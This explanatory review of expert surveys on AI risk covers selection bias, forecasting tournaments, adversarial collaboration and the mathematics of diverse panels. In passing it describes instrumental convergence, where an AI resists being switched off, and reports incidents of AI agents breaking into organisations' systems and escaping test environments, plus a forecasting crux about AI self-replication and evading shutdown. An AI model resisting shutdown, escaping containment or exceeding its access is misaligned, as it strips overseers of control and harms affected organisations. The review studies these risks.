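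The researchers asked all respondents to assume that the law already required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. This fixed what the law requires and whether anyone enforces it, which are two of the four parts of an adequacy judgement. The remaining question was narrower, so engineers and lawyers could more easily understand it in the same way.

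The three most popular measures were incident reporting combined with sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Depending on the risk, 70–91% of respondents agreed that incident reporting would be effective, compared with 62–87% for audits and 70–86% for risk assessments. Experts could also mark a measure as infeasible because the science was immature, but at least 91% accepted each one as feasible. The doubts mostly concerned checking customers' identities, making models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, and requiring companies to share safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

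In their written comments, however, many respondents raised concerns about the conditions the researchers had told them to assume. They warned that audits depend on the auditor's independence, that governments may lack the skills to audit AI, and that early risk assessments could become "security theatre". Uuk and colleagues concede that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures. A measure that 87% of experts consider effective under a competent regulator could still be inadequate in a country without one.

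The sample covered five fields, with 29 experts in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological and similar threats, and 8 in critical infrastructure. These fields are subjects rather than professions, so a lawyer and a programmer may both study discrimination. Uuk and colleagues report strong agreement across the groups on the three leading measures. Their chart shows which groups chose each measure for a list of ten, but they warn that it does not give the share of each group that did so. They publish no statistical test of the differences.

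Support for the same measure often depended on the risk. The share of respondents who thought that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective ranged from 51% to 84% across the four risks. Several respondents commented that tests before release work better for concrete dangers, such as biological weapons, than for gradual damage to democracy. A biologist and an election specialist could therefore disagree about whether testing is adequate because they have different dangers in mind.

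In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts how strongly they agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt each of 50 practices. The 51 who replied used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average for the whole list and for some of the practices on which the groups differed most.

| Practice | AI company staff | Academics | Civil society |
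|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Notify the government before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected people before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other AI companies before release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

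Company staff were the most supportive overall, yet they gave the lowest score to notifying the government. They were also less enthusiastic about pausing development if a model showed dangerous capabilities, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else. They gave the highest scores to access for independent researchers and other companies, so they did not reject outside scrutiny in general. They may have trusted people who understand the technology more than they trusted officials, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

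None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, but with groups of 25, 13 and 13 people, the survey could easily have missed real differences. By the same formula as before, a comparison of 25 people with 13 reliably detects only gaps of about one standard deviation or more.

The overall gap between company staff and each of the other groups counted as highly significant, but the researchers appear to have treated every rating as a separate observation. The 51 people gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 each, so one generous respondent could add 45 high scores to a group's total. The published test statistic for company staff and academics is 325,295, which confirms the problem, because a comparison of 25 people with 13 cannot produce a value above 25 × 13, or 325. A few people who tended to choose "strongly agree" could therefore account for much of the difference.

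Experts' agreement with general statements is also weak evidence of how they would weigh trade-offs. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the paper. In *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, one asks whether respondents would still support independent audits if these significantly delayed a product. An evaluator also points out that some of the practices came from the companies' current or planned policies, which may explain why company staff liked the list. Both evaluators still rated the paper highly, according to The Unjournal. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they consider broad principles a useful basis for detailed rules.

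Both surveys are old for this subject. Respondents in 2024 judged models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and neither panel had seen AI agents break into other organisations' systems, as they did in 2026. Someone who in 2023 gave little support to notifying the government might answer differently after the Australian government took almost three months to learn about an agent in its health statistics portal.

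### How far selection could explain the agreement

The people who declined to answer could have held very different views. Industry staff made up about 52 of the 303 people on Uuk and colleagues' list but only 6 of the 76 respondents, a response rate of about 12%, compared with 27% for academics and 29% for people at non-profit organisations. Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more concerned about AI than people in industry. With so few industry respondents, the survey provides little evidence about whether the engineers who would have to implement the measures consider them feasible.

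If the people who did not respond to Uuk and colleagues' survey were half as likely as respondents to consider audits effective, support among everyone invited would be about 54% for the risk on which audits scored best and 39% for the one on which they scored worst. For some risks, then, the survey could have found majority support for audits only because of who responded.

Schuett and colleagues' main result is much less vulnerable to non-response. Fifty of their 51 respondents supported independent audits of models. Even if all 41 people who did not reply were opposed, 54% of those invited would still be in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a greater concern, since the researchers acknowledge that their list probably favoured experts they already knew.

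The four studies in which most experts want stronger safeguards also draw on overlapping circles of people, so they are not independent confirmations of that view. At least eight of the 57 respondents whom Uuk and colleagues name, including David Manheim and Stephen Casper, are contributing authors of the Delphi study, and many of that study's contributing authors sat on its panel. Greg Sadler, another contributing author, works at Good Ancestors, which ran the Australian stress test, and Saeri was one of the experts in that test. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both of the earlier surveys, and Uuk and colleagues took many of their 27 measures from Schuett and colleagues' list.

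The way the experts were selected does not make their shared view wrong, and the evidence for it is stronger on some parts of adequacy than on others. People can check whether a law covers an incident and whether officials find out about it. The Australian government's review of the 2026 breach found enough gaps to make 18 recommendations, so the stress test panel had good reason to worry about the government's measures, regardless of how Good Ancestors chose the panel.

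There is much less evidence about how much harm better safeguards would prevent. Uuk and colleagues measured how effective experts believed safeguards to be, and they call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Without such data, the drop in the Delphi panel's estimate from 21.5% to 12% is an informed guess by people who chose to work on AI risk.

Surveying experts from outside that circle would help distinguish between the two explanations. Schuett and colleagues suggest including safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such experts judge safeguards as part of their job but have less reason than AI risk researchers to believe that AI is unusually dangerous. If they also found the safeguards inadequate after studying the same rules and incidents, selection would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement.

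## Why do experts disagree about the size of AI risk?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at under 1%. Any explanation of why experts disagree therefore has to cover disagreement within a profession as well as between professions.

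Some experts may know the arguments for danger better than others, or worried people may be more likely to answer surveys. Forecasting habits, values and employers could matter too.

### Familiarity with AI safety

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with almost any goal tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a system cannot reach its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. About 63% of respondents had never heard of the idea or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

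Respondents who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

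The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even some of that may reflect people's jobs, because safety researchers use these terms at work and may have chosen the work because they were already worried. For example, if 20 respondents knew scalable oversight and three of them (15%) trusted the off switch, excluding seven safety researchers who all distrusted it would leave three of 13 (23%) who trusted it. The gap with the 41% would shrink by almost a third.

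The table shows average agreement with five of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
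| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers were far less likely to trust the off switch or call the risks overstated. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The industry averages fit a group of 14. By the formula applied earlier to LEAP, comparing seven people with the academics reliably detects only gaps of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Safety researchers and academics differ by about 1.4 on whether the risks are overstated, so that gap is probably real. Academics and industry staff differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the same statement, which could easily be chance. Most of the safety researchers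 also came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey, so they may not be typical of their field.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, reading them should have made more difference, though a few minutes of reading may be too little to change people's minds.

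### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Field found that people's beliefs about AI tend to go together. The view he calls "AI as a controllable tool" is that AI resembles other software, can be switched off, and should be developed sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AI is more like a new species and will try to preserve itself.

These correlations don't prove that experts form two camps, because the same pattern would appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. Also, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

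Respondents' beliefs about AI also correlated with their preferences. Those who wanted human-level AI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about the off switch, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Trusting the off switch gives people less reason to delay AI, but wanting AI soon also gives them a reason to trust the off switch, and a single survey can't show which came first. All these answers predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so confidence in the off switch may have fallen since.

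Better knowledge would settle only some of these disagreements. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether a chatbot counts as an "agent" is partly a definitional question, and whether AI will resist being switched off is a causal one. Whether the benefits justify the risk is a moral question that a course on AI safety would not answer.

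### Who chooses to answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The study surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who questioned him on stage. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the talk. Before the talk, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among those 89 was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

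The two figures are not directly comparable. The surveys were more than two years apart, and only eight of the 89 Harvard respondents were faculty or academic researchers, while 13 were retired. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so they could not count on governments to step in. The AI researchers had no such instruction. They could also give any number, while the Harvard audience chose from seven bands. Anyone in that audience who picked the middle band, 40–60%, out of uncertainty counted as 50%.

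Another question shows the effect of selection more clearly because its wording was the same in three surveys. Respondents said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Concern may have grown since then, but a rise of 53 points within about two years is hard to believe. Most of the gap with the undergraduates probably comes from who chose to attend.

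At the same event, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is better evidence than Field's experiment that explanations can alarm newcomers, although the study had no control group and the speaker had argued for a high number. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave estimates no higher than those who knew little about it, whereas in Field's survey greater familiarity went with greater worry.

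Selection can distort the mean of a survey much more than the median. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%. If 40% of the worried group and 10% of the others answer a survey, the mean of the 130 replies is 18.8%, about twice the true mean of 9.5%, but the median is still 5%. The median would jump to 50% only if the worried researchers were more than nine times as likely to reply. A talk about everyone dying could plausibly attract worried people that disproportionately, but a general survey on the future of AI probably would not. The AI researchers' mean of 16.2% is therefore more vulnerable to selection than their median of 5%.

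### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats, including about 30 AI specialists. They forecast alone and then in teams, where they wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

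| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' estimated chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

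The gap between specialists and superforecasters isn't unique to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. But a discussion below the announcement quotes extinction estimates for nuclear weapons of 0.55% for specialists and 0.074% for superforecasters, a ratio of about seven, compared with eight for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats. Some participants apparently thought the world was more fragile in general, whatever they knew about AI.

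Selection probably also contributed to the disagreement. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19%). One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which could make them more willing to accept arguments about extinction. The commenter suggested giving participants personality tests to check this.

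Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence as statisticians recommend, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate supports their explanation better than the pattern of forecasts does, because someone who sincerely expects AI to be harmless until it surpasses people, and deadly afterwards, would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for 2100.

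The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI specialists in the top fifth put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters scored better mainly by predicting one another well. That may only show that they belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts.

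Asking for percentages may inflate estimates of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were lower by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views, but nobody had tested this. If the format affected specialists more than superforecasters, it could explain part of the gap between them.

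### Two months of structured argument

Some critics blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. One participant said written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complex topics, and another said people often seemed to have written their notes in a hurry. In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

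Researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. The sceptics had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and the researchers expected the concerned group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Selecting participants this way guaranteed a large gap between the groups, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far specialists in general differ from forecasters.

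The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, held about 35 moderated video calls and practised summarising each other's arguments. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not the sceptics' arguments. By the end, the sceptics understood the case for danger well and remained sceptical. This is stronger evidence against the ignorance explanation than Field's brief reading experiment.

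This stubbornness also occurs in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that no one's had, and 41% that it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether the groups disagreed about the next few years. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would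 rise from 0.1% to 1%.

The sceptics expected to learn little from the question because they thought the event so unlikely. They gave it a 1% chance and predicted that it would raise their estimate of AI risk by 0.9 percentage points, so the average expected rise was only 0.009 points. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5. The agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 showed part of this ability, so the sceptics' 1% chance now looks too low. But if the sceptics updated as they predicted, even a positive answer would raise their estimate of AI risk only to 1%, far below the concerned group's.

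The groups' long-term forecasts were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The table shows how the gap shrinks as the definition of harm broadens and the period lengthens.

| Harm caused by AI | Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
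| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

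Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar quotes, shows how such arguments can widen a disagreement. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build advanced AI that can plan, an 80% chance of strong incentives to use it and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He then gave a 65% chance that some of the systems in use would seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. These multiply to 13.5%. Someone who put each figure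 a third lower would get 2.7%, a fifth of Carlsmith's answer, without strongly disagreeing about any one step.

Professional training could affect how much weight people give such arguments. A 2026 essay from Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI, compares scientific norms with court rules, which exclude some evidence even when it is informative. The essay argues that these strict standards usually serve science well but may be too slow for AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. An expert used to such standards may give speculative dangers a low probability, or refuse to give one.

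Specialists and superforecasters seem to agree more on nearer, more concrete dangers. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said the two groups had been relatively aligned so far on how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't favour either side.

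### Nuclear waste and chemicals

Research on older technologies gives more support to the idea that a scientist's field matters. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they also saw greater environmental risk overall.

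Groups of experts may disagree because they know different parts of the problem. With nuclear waste, for example, an engineer may think first of how a storage container works, and a biologist of what radiation does to living tissue. They may also disagree because people with different values choose different fields. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, suggested that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society.

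An expert's employer may also affect how they judge risk. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government viewed chemical risks differently. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. A Canadian follow-up, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their affiliation, gender and worldview.

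There is good reason to expect the same pattern with AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values and ideology influence scientists' views of risk, especially when they work at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists have animal studies to draw on, but nobody has data on an AI-caused extinction, so values have more room to influence an estimate. Slovic also points out that whoever defines a risk largely determines which solution looks best.

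But the professions involved in AI may be less distinct than those involved in nuclear power. Life scientists rarely build reactors, while many of the people most worried about AI are computer scientists who study or build it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the field. Many AI policy experts also have technical training.

LEAP's finding of little difference between professions does not contradict Barke and Jenkins-Smith's nuclear study, because LEAP's finding concerned the pace of AI progress and the nuclear study measured views of danger. The nuclear study also had a much larger sample, of 1,011 people. If a quarter of them were life scientists, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the life scientists and the rest. The smallest gap LEAP could detect between computer scientists and policy researchers was twice that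 size. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations could be real and still matter little to a government.

### Employers, peers and careers

Someone whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to think it safe, but the evidence that this affects experts' estimates is mixed. Industry staff in Field's survey were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were probably only 14 of them and they differed little from academics. They were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time. Company staff in the survey by Schuett and colleagues also supported safety practices overall but were lukewarm about notifying the government. If employers' interests shaped their answers, the effect was strongest on rules that would constrain their companies.

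Other groups have incentives too. The work of safety researchers and the charities that fund them is more important if the danger is large. Academics may gain attention from an alarming prediction or lose the respect of colleagues who think it unscientific. Superforecasters have built their reputations on accuracy and have less at stake in whether AI is dangerous, but their usual incentive to be accurate is weak for forecasts about 2100.

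Colleagues' opinions may matter as much as an employer's. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but they acknowledge that people may also go along with their group. Either way, two people with the same training could reach very different estimates of AI risk if one works among AI safety researchers and the other among sceptics.

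People who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree about what to do. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered a 1% risk very high, and one argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. In the earlier tournament, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes.

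None of these studies can separate the effect of a job from the views that led someone to take it. Working at an AI company may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more willing to work there. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its researchers could compare members' estimates before and after they change employers. If the estimates shift after people join an AI company, the new job is a likely cause. If those people were already less worried than their colleagues before they left, the difference began with who chose to move.

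## Does mixing professions make a panel's estimates more accurate?

Experts can disagree about AI risk because they know different parts of the problem, or because they have different values and careers. A government that can't tell who is right might average the estimates of a panel drawn from several professions, hoping that an engineer who guesses too low will offset an official who guesses too high. That works only if the professions make different mistakes, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do on AI risk. The evidence comes from other subjects, such as biosecurity, nuclear proliferation and epidemics.

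### Page's identity

The usual mathematical case for diverse panels comes from the social scientist Scott Page, who states it in the lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity* as "Crowd Error = Average Error − Diversity". Crowd error is the squared gap between the panel's average answer and the truth. Average error is the mean squared gap between the members' answers and the truth. Diversity is the mean squared gap between the members' answers and the panel's average. Adding a lawyer to a panel of engineers therefore increases diversity in this sense only if the lawyer gives a different number.

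With estimates s₁ to sₙ, an average of c and a true value of θ, the identity is:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

Suppose three experts estimate what share of a country's hospitals will suffer a cyberattack next year, and the true figure turns out to be 20%.

| Expert | Estimate | Squared gap from the truth (20%) | Squared gap from the panel's average (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 400 |
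| B | 30% | 100 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 900 | 400 |
| Average | 30% | 366.7 | 266.7 |

The panel's average is 10 points too high, so its squared error is 100. This equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared difference from the panel's average (366.7 − 266.7 = 100). The two are always equal because each member's error is the panel's error plus the member's difference from the average. Those differences sum to zero, so the cross terms in the average squared error do too.

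The best-known example is Francis Galton's 1907 study of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. In Page's figures for it, the squared error of the average guess (0.6) equals the average squared error of the individual guesses (2,956.0) minus the variance of the guesses (2,955.4). The typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound.

The identity also holds for yes-or-no events, where the outcome counts as 0 or 100%. If the three experts' figures were chances of an attack, and the attack happened, their Brier scores would average 0.517, while their averaged forecast would score 0.490. If it did not happen, the scores would be 0.117 and 0.090. Averaging improves the score by 0.027 either way.

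The identity guarantees only that the panel will do no worse than its average member. The panel may do worse than most of its members, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. In the hospital example, the panel was no closer to the truth than A or B.

The guarantee also applies only to the mean, not the median. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the mean beats a randomly chosen answer, in expectation, under any measure of error that penalises large misses more than proportionately. If two experts say 5%, one says 35%, and the truth is 35%, the median has a squared error of 900, while the members average 600. Medians are often the safer choice when a few answers are extreme, but Page's argument does not cover the medians that LEAP and other panels usually report.

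A more serious mistake is to read the identity as proof that more spread means less error. If expert C had said 90% instead of 50%, the spread would have risen from 267 to 1,156, but the average error would have risen to 1,700 and the panel's squared error from 100 to 544. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a two-person example in which the spread more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. It criticises Page for blurring this point in a lecture, but acknowledges that he makes it clearly in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that choosing the group with the largest diversity makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

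Page and the economist Lu Hong also have a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", under which a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* argues that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes, for example, that a hundred identical Einsteins working together do no better than one, and that the group never disagrees. The paper also proves the opposite result from slightly different assumptions. Even without these problems, the theorem would be a poor guide to risk panels, because it covers problems where members recognise a better solution when they see it, and nobody can recognise the correct probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

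In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) tested whether groups whose guesses vary more are more accurate. They had students at the University of São Paulo guess three quantities, then drew 10,000 random groups of each of several sizes from the answers. In groups of 10 to 60, the correlation between a group's spread and its error ranged from −0.11 to 0.28. For spread to be a useful guide to accuracy, the correlation would have had to be strongly negative. All the students were in science or engineering, so the experiment did not test a mixture of professions.

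| Quantity | True value | Average guess | Students beaten by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets in a jar | 636 | 531 | 70% |
| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 85% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 63% |

For the paper strip, larger groups were more likely to come within 5% of the truth. For the jar, groups of five did best, with a 14% chance of coming that close. Groups of 20 or more did worse than a single student picked at random, because the students tended to guess too low and a large group's estimate was reliably too low.

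### Why shared errors matter more than numbers

Whether extra people help depends on how far their errors overlap. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if two experts always miss in the same direction by proportionate amounts, and 0 if one expert's miss reveals nothing about the other's. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent experts:

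n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 40 experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the panel is worth about 3 independent experts, since 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1. Inviting more people hardly helps, because at that correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Suppose the 40 experts are ten engineers, ten policy analysts, ten security specialists and ten lawyers, and that their errors still have a correlation of 0.3 within each profession but 0.1 across professions. Each expert has nine colleagues from the same profession and 30 from others, so the divisor becomes 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.1 = 6.7, and the panel is equivalent to about six independent experts. If the correlation across professions is also 0.3, the divisor returns to 12.7 and mixing professions does not make the estimate more accurate.

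The table shows what this means if each expert's typical error is 20 percentage points. The correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI risk.

| Panel | Correlation within / across professions | Worth in independent experts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 independent experts | 0 / 0 | 40 | 3 points |
| 40 from one profession | 0.3 / – | 3.1 | 11 points |
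| 10 from each of four professions | 0.3 / 0.1 | 6.0 | 8 points |
| 10 from each of four professions | 0.3 / 0.3 | 3.1 | 11 points |
| 1 from each of four professions | – / 0.1 | 3.1 | 11 points |

With these numbers, four people from different professions are about as accurate as 40 from the same one. But even the best mixed panel in the table is far less accurate than 40 independent experts would be.

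The calculation also assumes that the experts are not all biased in the same direction. Page's slides give a fuller formula, in which the expected squared error of a panel of n members is its squared average bias, plus 1/n of the members' average variance, plus (n − 1)/n of the average covariance between them. Only the variance term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If every profession tends to underestimate a risk by 10 points, a mixed panel will too.

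In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the general theory that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The decision scientist Anil Gaba writes in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that the views of ten similar experts may contain only as much information as those of two or three independent ones. Close agreement among similar experts can also make a decision-maker too confident, since it may reflect shared sources rather than strong evidence.

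Researchers can measure the overlap by giving experts questions whose answers are already known. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's best estimate was above or below the true value in panels assembled at the Technical University of Delft. They could reject independence between the experts in about half the panels, mostly those with many test questions. In a panel of eight on how material disperses, part of a study for American and European nuclear authorities, the average correlation was 0.55. Among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents, it was 0.32. By the formula above, the eight were equivalent to fewer than two independent experts and the five to about two. These conversions are rough because Kallen and Cooke compared only the direction of the errors. Gaba mentions research that found an average correlation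 of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts.

These figures suggest that 0.3 is a cautious assumption for the correlation within a profession. They are much weaker evidence about the correlation across professions, which determines whether mixing helps. Gaba attributes overlap to shared information, shared methods, conversation and moving in the same circles, all of which can also occur across professions. Engineers and lawyers who work on AI safety often read the same reports and attend the same events, so their errors may be more correlated than their different training suggests.

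### Reputation and specialist knowledge

Instead of mixing professions, a government could ask the most distinguished experts. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this approach in *Expert Status and Performance* with 123 people in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person to do. They answered five to ten factual questions whose answers came from unpublished experiments, regulators' databases and similar sources. After seeing and discussing one another's estimates, they answered again in private.

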